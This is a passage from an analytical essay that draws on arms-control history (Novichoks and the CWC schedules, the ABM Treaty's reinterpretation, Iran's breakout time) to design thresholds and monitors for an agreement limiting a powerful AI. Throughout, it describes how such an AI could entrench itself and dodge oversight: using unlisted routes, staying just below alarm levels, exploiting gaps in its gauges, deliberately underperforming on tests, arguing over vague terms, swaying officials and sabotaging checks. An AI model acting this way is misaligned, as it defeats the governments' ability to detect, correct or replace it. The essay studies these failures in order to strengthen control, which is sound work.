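An agreement with an AI could have the same structure. The governments in the running example could forbid any arrangement that leaves humans unable to replace the AI, and keep their list of five steps as a guide for inspectors. The hospitals' dependence would then be a breach, but inspectors following the list would still check only armies, data centres and factories.

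### How Novichoks stayed off the list

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists began to develop in the 1970s, according to former Soviet weapons scientists cited in *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a listing might have exposed intelligence sources and would have told other countries about a new class of weapon. When the treaty opened for signature in 1993, it therefore banned Novichoks without listing them. Russia has always denied making them.

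Negotiators who discover a route to entrenchment may face a similar choice. If they write it into a published list, they teach it to every other AI that reads the list.

A chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme later published structures for the agents in a book. Kelle writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but had no information they could independently verify, and the schedules stayed unchanged.

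On 4 March 2018, attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement. By 12 April, laboratories working for the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. That June, a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

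Because the general ban already covered the agent, Britain and its allies could call the attack a violation without first amending the treaty, and they expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. But the ban had not led inspectors to the agent before somebody used it, and members now wanted it on the list.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. On 30 November Russia proposed five additions of its own, one of which covered agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus in January 2019, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February the council rejected the Russian package because members could not agree that the fifth addition met the criteria for Schedule 1.

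Members then had 90 days to object. On 9 April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members. Russia offered to merge them, but the three sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed element, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus (CBW Events, *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)*, 2019). Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* quotes the head of the OPCW as saying this was the list's first update.

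OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that such changes bind every member 180 days after formal notification, without ratification by any parliament. This is quick for a treaty, but the change still took effect only on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the joint proposal and 826 days after the attack. In the running example, in 200 days the AI could finish a factory able to house it. If the governments amended their list at the OPCW's pace, the factory would run for more than a year before their ban on it took effect.

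### What listing changed, and what it missed

Once Novichoks were on Schedule 1, members had to declare any facility that made them, report its planned work every year and allow the OPCW to inspect it. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt. Costanzi and Koblentz note that members also did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents had originated.

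Listing also helped with identification, because the OPCW added data on some of the new entries to the reference database its laboratories use to recognise chemicals. The list therefore affected what inspectors were equipped to find as well as where they went.

The new entries were very broad. Kelle calculates that one family's description covers about 300 billion possible chemicals. Yet on 20 August 2020, 74 days after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. He had been poisoned with an unlisted Novichok that combined features of two of the new entries without falling under either. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) reports that the OPCW confirmed the poisoning on 6 October, corroborating findings by laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden.

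This case is evidence that a list covering hundreds of billions of items can still miss the next one used. It is weaker evidence for the nearest unblocked strategy, which it closely resembles, since nothing published shows that the attackers chose the agent because it was unlisted. They may have had it in stock, and the general ban covered it even though the list did not.

In April 2020, two outside experts, Costanzi and Koblentz, warned that the amendment left out one known family of Novichoks and covered only a single member of another. The agent used on Navalny seems to have belonged to the missing family. This was an overlooked route, since the information was in print four months before the attack and members had just spent more than a year negotiating the list.

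Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. He would keep the schedules as a tool for verification and have members reaffirm the general purpose criterion. He also points out that a customs officer, unlike a chemist, probably cannot tell whether a substance fits a broad entry that describes a family of chemicals. Broader entries therefore lose some of the ease of checking that made a list attractive.

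The weakness of the general ban is that members must decide to enforce it. After the 2020 poisoning, Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but it never happened. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members asked Russia four questions under the treaty's clarification procedure. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. Members could also have demanded immediate access to a Russian site through what the treaty calls a challenge inspection, but none did.

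Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. In FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), the five governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and called this a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Epibatidine is not on the official lists of chemical weapons, but Adevărul's *Otrăvirea opozantului Aleksei Navalnîi și dreptul internațional* explains that the treaty's wider principle can cover any toxic substance used with hostile intent.

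Russia denied the accusation. According to Lenta.ru's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту с опровержением заявлений Запада об отравлении Навального* (2026), its envoy also argued that the OPCW could not discuss the case because toxins fall under the separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons. That argument is hard to reconcile with Article II, which covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", or with Schedule 1, which has included the natural toxins ricin and saxitoxin from the start. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, so accepting the argument would have moved the case to a forum where nobody could investigate it. On 18 February, FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours a tougher line on Russia, wrote that OPCW members had still not started a formal investigation.

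A general ban also has to use general words, and governments sometimes leave these vague on purpose. CBW Events reports that the treaty's ambiguous terms, including "law enforcement", were part of the compromises that made agreement possible. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years about whether the exception for law enforcement allowed this. In 2021, despite Russia's opposition, the members' annual conference decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that spraying such chemicals was inconsistent with that exception.

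### A clause for technology that did not exist yet

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles. Both feared that if one side had a good shield, the other would build more missiles, or the shielded side could strike first more safely. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Article V banned both from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

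Missile defences at the time consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might replace all three, but they could not list devices that nobody had designed. Under a supplement called Agreed Statement D, if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared that could substitute for the existing components, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" in a joint commission and to agreement through a treaty amendment.

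The clause attracted little attention until 1983, when President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other space-based weapons. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted developing and testing systems based on other physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case for this broad reading.

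The dispute turned on the treaty's definition of an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer argued that the definition covered only those three components, so Article V did not apply to lasers. Otherwise, he said, the parties would not have needed Agreed Statement D. Defenders of the traditional, narrow reading replied that "currently" marked the three components as examples. They held that the treaty already covered any device that did the same job, and that Agreed Statement D dealt with new devices at fixed land sites, which Article V did not mention.

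| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a laser defence at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a laser defence in space | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Deploying either without amending the treaty | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The negotiators could not settle the argument. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, defended the narrow reading, while Paul Nitze, who had served under him, came to support the broad one. The Soviet Union rejected the broad reading. The joint commission could not rule on the question either, because it had no neutral members and could act only when both governments agreed.

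Domestic politics restrained the American government instead. Within days of McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz said the broad reading was justified but the programme would keep to the narrow one. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and concluded that the Senate had approved the treaty on the narrow reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the treaty, and left six months later.

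On both readings, Agreed Statement D still barred each side from deploying a new kind of defence until the other agreed, and neither deployed one while the treaty lasted. But the United States had nothing ready to deploy in the 1980s, so this part of the clause was never seriously tested.

More specific terms could still be disputed, but they were harder to evade. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. Satellite images were enough to show that the radar was in the wrong place, but they could not have settled what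 "currently" meant.

A general standard in an agreement with an AI would contain many phrases like "other physical principles". If it forbade the AI to leave humans "unable to replace it", the AI could argue that the hospitals could replace it in five years, and that five years of poor treatment is different from inability. It would probably argue better than Sofaer did. The agreement should therefore name the people who decide what its words mean, give the AI no vote among them, and forbid any new kind of step until they approve it. A clause that only made such steps "subject to discussion" would let the AI continue as long as it could prolong the talks.

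Negotiators would also have to guard against reinterpretation by their own side. The broad reading of the ABM Treaty came thirteen years after signing, from a government that wanted the new technology. A health minister who liked the AI's results would have a similar reason to read a standard as allowing more than the negotiators had meant. In the ABM case, a separate legislature that controlled funding restrained the government. An AI might have no comparable internal check, and it could try to influence the officials who interpreted the agreement.

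### Breakout time

Iran reached its nuclear agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States on 14 July 2015. Iran said that its programme was peaceful, but the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Enrichment increases the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. That share is 0.7 per cent in natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent in the fuel for most reactors, and about 90 per cent in weapons.

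The American negotiators designed the limits around breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. This standard is general because it refers to a property of the whole programme, not to any forbidden act. It also linked several limits, so that a country with a smaller stock of uranium could keep more centrifuges for the same breakout time.

| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement |
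|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67 per cent |
| American estimate of breakout time | 2 to 3 months | at least 12 months |

The estimate rests on a simple relation. If W is the amount of enrichment work needed, n the number of centrifuges and s the work that each can do in a year, then the breakout time in years is

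T = W / (n × s).

Engineers measure the work in separative work units. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, and each of Iran's oldest centrifuges does at most about one unit a year, so with 5,000 machines T is about a year. The stock matters because most of the work has already been done on low-enriched uranium. If Iran had a large enough stock, W would fall to about 1,300 units and T to about three months. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 per cent, only about 1 per cent of the work would remain, and the same machines could finish it in about four days. Real estimates also allow for breakdowns and the time needed to rearrange the machines.

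The measure assumed that Iran would use a known process. Newer centrifuges can do at least five times as much work as the oldest ones, which would cut a year to 73 days or less. The agreement therefore restricted research on better centrifuges and barred Iran from using any other enrichment method. It used this short list of permitted methods to keep the general standard meaningful. The measure was also cautious in one respect, because it left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon.

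Another assumption was that Iran would use sites that inspectors knew about. Iran had kept two enrichment plants secret before, at Natanz until 2002 and at Fordow until 2009. A hidden plant with 3,000 centrifuges of the better kind could produce enough for a bomb in four months (5,000 / 15,000 of a year), while the official breakout time remained at a year. To guard against this, inspectors monitored uranium mines and mills, and workshops that made centrifuge parts. A secret programme would have needed its own secret sources of uranium and parts, and inspectors had a chance of noticing each one. The agreement gave at most 24 days to resolve disputes over access to suspected sites elsewhere.

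Breakout time is an example of a threshold at a stage that many routes share. Every uranium bomb needs enriched uranium, whatever its design or the reason for building it. Plutonium is the other known material for a first bomb, and the agreement blocked that route separately by requiring Iran to remove the core of its reactor at Arak.

The agreement broke down after President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and began restoring sanctions, not because Iran found a hole in the measure. Before the withdrawal, international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. From July 2019 Iran exceeded them one after another. It cut back inspectors' access in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April. By July 2024 the American Secretary of State put breakout time at one or two weeks.

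In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In August France, Germany and Britain triggered the return of United Nations sanctions, which took effect in September. On 18 October Iran declared itself no longer bound. When the bombing began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and for months afterwards inspectors could not confirm where it was.

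The measure worked well as an alarm. Governments could follow the fall from a year to a few weeks almost as it happened, but they could not agree on a response, partly because the country that had insisted most on the measure had left the agreement. In terms of the timing condition, detection took months at most, but the response took years. A future government could abandon an agreement with an AI just as easily, and the AI would then be free of its limits without having breached them.

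### Partners who understood the same physics

All three agreements relied on the parties having roughly equal scientific understanding. The parties differed in wealth and weapons, and each had secrets, but none knew laws of nature that the others did not. The Salisbury agent was on no list, but OPCW chemists identified it within 39 days of the attack because it harmed people in a way they already understood. They could also assess Russia's proposed additions to the schedules and judge that one did not belong. American and Soviet physicists both knew what a laser could do to a missile, so their governments were arguing about whether the device was allowed, not about what it was.

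The Iranian case depends most on this equality. Inspectors could estimate s because other countries had built and tested similar centrifuges, and W because the physics is the same everywhere. Iran could hide centrifuges or build better ones, but it could not avoid the work that enrichment requires.

With a superintelligence, humans would lose that common ground. Suppose governments calculated that any AI using the best methods known to human experts would need at least a year to become entrenched. If the AI knew a method five times as fast, it would need only 73 days, the same figure as for the better centrifuges. Inspectors in Iran could count those centrifuges and look up how fast they worked, but governments would not know the speed of a method only the AI knew, and might not recognise the equipment for it.

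## Whether the weaker party can set and check a general threshold in time

Under a general standard, governments would have to choose an alarm level without knowing how much the AI needed to entrench itself. A simple model illustrates the consequences for them of a wrong estimate. The model does not come from the literature, and its figures are invented.

### The warning-time model

Suppose the governments measure one property of the AI, such as the computing power it controls, and the amount doubles every d days. Let A be the alarm level and C the critical level, which is the least amount that suffices for entrenchment by the best route the AI knows. The warning time is how long the property takes to grow from A to C:

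W = d × log₂(C / A).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. If d is 30 and the alarm level is one-sixteenth of the critical level, there are four doublings, so the governments have 120 days. In the factory example they needed 65 days with monthly inspections and 42 with weekly ones, so 120 days would be enough with either schedule.

But they can estimate the critical level only from the routes they know about. If the AI finds a route that needs an eighth of the resources, the true critical level is only twice the alarm level, and the warning time falls to 30 days. If it finds one that needs a sixteenth, it already has enough when the alarm goes off.

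| Resources the AI's best route needs, compared with the estimate | Warning time | Enough with monthly inspections (65 days)? | Enough with weekly inspections (42 days)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 120 days | Yes | Yes |
| Half | 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| A quarter | 60 days | No | Yes |
| An eighth | 30 days | No | No |
| A sixteenth | None | No | No |

Each halving of the critical level shortens the governments' warning by one doubling time. Faster growth also shortens it. If the property doubled every 10 days, the same alarm level would give only 40 days' warning, even with a perfect estimate.

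### From an unknown route to an unknown number

Under a general standard, unforeseen routes therefore still matter, because they make the critical level uncertain. This is an improvement over a list if the governments can limit how wrong their estimate of that level might be, because they can then add a safety margin, which they can't do with a list. To allow for a route that requires only an eighth of the level needed for any route they know, and still have 65 days to respond, they would set the alarm at about one thirty-sixth of their estimate. (The lower requirement accounts for three doublings and the response time for 2.2.) They could do this without knowing anything else about the route.

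It is hard to know whether eight is the right number. Physics sometimes sets a limit, as it did for enriching uranium, but there is no science for calculating how much more efficient the best possible way to influence a legislature might be than the best way humans know.

A safety margin doesn't help if the AI's route doesn't depend on the property the threshold measures. For example, influencing 20 officials takes almost no computing power, so governments can't set a computing-power threshold low enough to catch it and still have a working AI. Tarsney's proof that no single ranking of power fits every goal is another reason to measure several properties, but governments would still have to guess which properties the AI's route will depend on.

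The critical level can also fall while the AI's electricity use stays the same. An AI that understood the agreement might keep just below the alarm level and look for routes that need less electricity. Even ordinary progress in chips would help it. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so the electricity needed for a given amount of computing halves roughly every 18 months. Suppose the alarm were set at one-sixteenth of the critical level and the AI needed electricity only to run computers. The critical level would then fall to the alarm level in about six years, even if the AI never used more electricity. The governments would have to keep lowering the alarm level, but by then the hospitals might be using all the electricity the old level allowed.

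### Paying for a margin

People may not leave a large enough safety margin even when they know they need one. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, members could pay into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

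Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, their chance was 42%. Learning halfway through that the range was $84 to $156 didn't help, but learning that it was $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61%. With only ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be due to luck. In an earlier one-round experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, 80% of groups succeeded when the threshold was 150, and none did when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160.

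In the newer experiment, only two of the ten groups with the narrowest range of possible critical levels paid in the $22 a person that would have made them completely safe. The players risked small sums and had no opponent, so the result may not carry over to governments. But governments that share the burden of a low alarm level would face a similar temptation to plan for the middle of the range. Against an AI that searches for the easiest route, they need to plan for the lowest critical level in the range.

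### The cost in false alarms

Harmless growth will cross a lower alarm level more often. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same trade-off. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed four figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements: how much material matters, how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. An agreement with an AI would need all four figures.

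Suppose the AI's use of resources rises sharply 1,000 times a year for harmless reasons, such as an epidemic or a new hospital, and once because of a real breach. The inspectors' test flags 95% of breaches and 5% of harmless rises. They can expect 50 false alarms a year and 0.95 real ones, so only about one alarm in fifty is real. If a lower alarm level raised the false-alarm rate to 20%, about one alarm in 210 would be real.

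Fifty-one alarms a year are manageable if the first response takes little effort. A team that spent five working days on each would need about 255 days, roughly a full working year. Throwing the switch 51 times a year would be unreasonable, so the governments would investigate first, which adds to the time to detection. Their investigators would also have to tell the one real breach from the 50 harmless rises, and they might fail if the AI's route was hard to understand.

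Governments that kept finding nothing would probably respond less and less. If each false alarm made them 2% less likely to act on the next, their chance of acting would fall to about 36% after 50 false alarms (0.98^50). Stix and colleagues similarly worry that, without an agreed definition of loss of control, people in public debate may "cry wolf" over lesser events and leave others sceptical of the real danger.

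### After detection

In the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" (January 1961), the strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the American arms control agency, argued that even very good inspections would not deter a state that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". His earlier RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), likewise concluded that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains.

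Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé expected violations to go unanswered. The injured country may not want to put its other policies at risk. World opinion is a weak sanction because people soon forget. A response that only restores the earlier military balance leaves the violator no worse off for having tried, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters better but requires a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

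These reasons apply at least as strongly to the running example. The governments have hospitals to protect, and merely confiscating the AI's extra computers would only restore the earlier situation. Suppose entrenchment is worth 100 to the AI, and the governments detect 95% of its attempts and stop every one they detect. If the AI loses nothing when it is stopped, each attempt is worth 5 to it on average, and a penalty of a little over 5 would remove the incentive. But if the governments act on only half of the breaches they detect, the penalty must be more than 110, which is more than entrenchment is worth. Permanent shutdown might be that large a penalty, but the governments would also lose their medical and freight services.

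By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of which had special bodies to deal with violations. Yet Roberts found few cases where anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. He also observed that countries rarely help to punish violations that don't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Similarly, a government whose hospitals still had plenty of experienced doctors might see no urgent reason to back a shutdown to help a country that was short of them.

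The AI could also argue its case. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested how people react when a foreign government is accused of military aggression or human rights abuses. Support for punishment fell among both the American public and foreign policy professionals when the accused government denied the facts, and also when it claimed that special circumstances meant the law did not apply. A rebuttal from an international organisation cancelled the effect of the denials but only part of the effect of the claims about special circumstances.

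If people react to an AI in the same way, that is a reason to prefer listed thresholds. If an AI denies opening a forbidden factory, inspectors can produce photographs. But an AI whose computing power has doubled can admit it and say that an epidemic made the increase necessary.

### Goodhart's law

This all assumes that the governments can trust their measurements. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. A later and better-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

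Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. Anyone who selects for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. A measure that works in ordinary conditions may fail in extreme ones, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm beyond its design limits. A regulator's intervention can change the relationship between the measure and the goal. Somebody with different goals can also break that relationship. They call this the adversarial form. They add that these effects matter more as people or machines put more effort into optimising the measure.

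An agreement encourages the adversarial form, because the governments would treat a low reading as evidence that the AI had little power, while the AI might want both low readings and a great deal of power. A measure that is accurate on average gives little protection. Suppose the AI could grow in 1,000 ways, and a gauge of its power is exactly right for 999 of them but reads 100 times too low for the other. The average error is small, but an AI that finds the exception can use it every time. In the warning-time model, a reading 100 times too low delays the warning by 6.6 doublings, or about 200 days, which is more than the 120 days of warning available. If no way of growing could make the gauge read less than half the true value, the delay would be at most 30 days.

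*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a related result, that the law's effect depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the true goal are. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can harm the goal, which is the strong form of the law. In the weak form, further pushing is merely useless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also treats the sizes of the gaps as important, but does not assume that the gap is independent of the goal. This version of the theory suits an agreement better, because an AI would try to make the gap largest where its real power was greatest.

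Negotiators should therefore prefer a crude measure with a known limit on its error to a subtler one without such a limit. Electricity use is a poor measure of an AI's power over people, but engineers can say how much computing a given supply could support with known chips. Nobody can say how far a persuasion test might understate the skill of an AI that is hiding it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not cover deliberate manipulation because the researchers thought their models were too weak for it. They considered it plausible that later systems would be capable of it. By 2026, models' attempts to cheat were already making METR's results hard to interpret.

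An AI could hide growth by putting it where nobody measures it, or by making it look like the harmless kind. Governments could ask other AI systems to look for both, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a system with the wrong goals might sabotage the checks it was assigned.

### Several measures at once

Adding gauges can reduce both missed breaches and false alarms. The table uses the earlier figures of 1,000 harmless rises and one breach a year. It assumes that each gauge flags 95% of breaches and 5% of harmless rises, and that the gauges fail independently.

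| When the alarm goes off | Chance of catching the breach | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge, used alone | 95% | 50 | 2% |
| Any one of three gauges | 99.99% | 143 | 0.7% |
| At least two of three | 99.3% | 7 | 12% |
| All three | 86% | 0.1 | 87% |

Requiring two gauges out of three is better in every respect than relying on one. About one alarm in eight would be real, and governments would be much more likely to keep responding at that rate than at one in fifty.

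All of this depends on the gauges failing for unrelated reasons. An epidemic would increase the AI's computing, its electricity use and the advice it gives, so gauges of all three would raise false alarms together. Deception can also defeat several gauges at once. If there is a 10% chance that the AI knows a trick that fools them all, the governments have at least a 10% chance of missing a breach, no matter how many gauges they add.

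Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores are correlated partly because both depend on test-taking skill, so a teacher who coaches pupils in that skill changes both scores. An AI that deliberately did badly could similarly lower its scores on many capability tests at once, so the governments might learn little more from ten such tests than from one.

The governments would do better with gauges that rely on different people and different physical facts. Grid engineers could read the electricity meters, hospitals could work without the AI on days chosen at random, and human experts could plant flawed recommendations to see whether officials noticed. A trick that made a meter read low would not also hide a hospital's dependence on the AI.

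However, these three gauges measure different things. If hospitals became dependent on the AI while its electricity use stayed level and officials remained careful, only one gauge would respond, and a rule that required two would not be triggered. To apply a two-out-of-three rule to each property, the governments would need nine gauges, and they would have to find three separate ways to measure something as vague as influence over officials.

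### Listed thresholds with a general backstop

Negotiators could combine the two approaches, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If the AI crossed a listed threshold, such as starting to build a factory that could house it, the governments would throw the switch without further debate. A general standard would cover everything else. If two of the three gauges of any property reached the alarm level, the AI would have to stop growing until the governments voted to let it resume.

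Making the response automatic would deal with part of Iklé's problem, because governments that could not agree would leave the restriction in place. It would also remove the 20 days allowed for reaching agreement, cutting the time needed with weekly inspections from 42 days to 22 (7 + 5 + 10). That fits within the 30 days of warning left by a route that needs an eighth of the expected resources. But every false alarm would also stop the AI's growth, so the governments could accept this only if the false-alarm rate were low.

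The list would also help the general standard. If the negotiators list the routes they know that need the fewest resources, the AI must use routes that need more or find easy ones the negotiators missed. Each doubling in the resources needed for its best remaining route adds 30 days of warning. Early, definite markers also have slight experimental support. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game with a known threshold in which groups that had to reach an intermediate target halfway through were modestly more likely to reach the final one.

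However, the AI chooses which part of the agreement to test, so it can leave the listed thresholds alone and look for an unlisted route that uses little of anything the governments measure. The list would then add no protection, and might do harm if inspectors relaxed after finding that no listed threshold had been crossed.

The list and the gauges are also likely to miss the same routes. Suppose each has a 5% chance of missing the AI's route. If those failures were independent, both would miss it only once in 400 cases. But if negotiators forgot about hospital dependence when they wrote the list, they would probably forget to measure it too, so the chance that both miss the route would be close to 5%. The governments could have one team write the list and another, which had not seen it, choose what to measure. This should reduce the number of routes that both teams overlook, but it would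 not help with a route that no human would think of.
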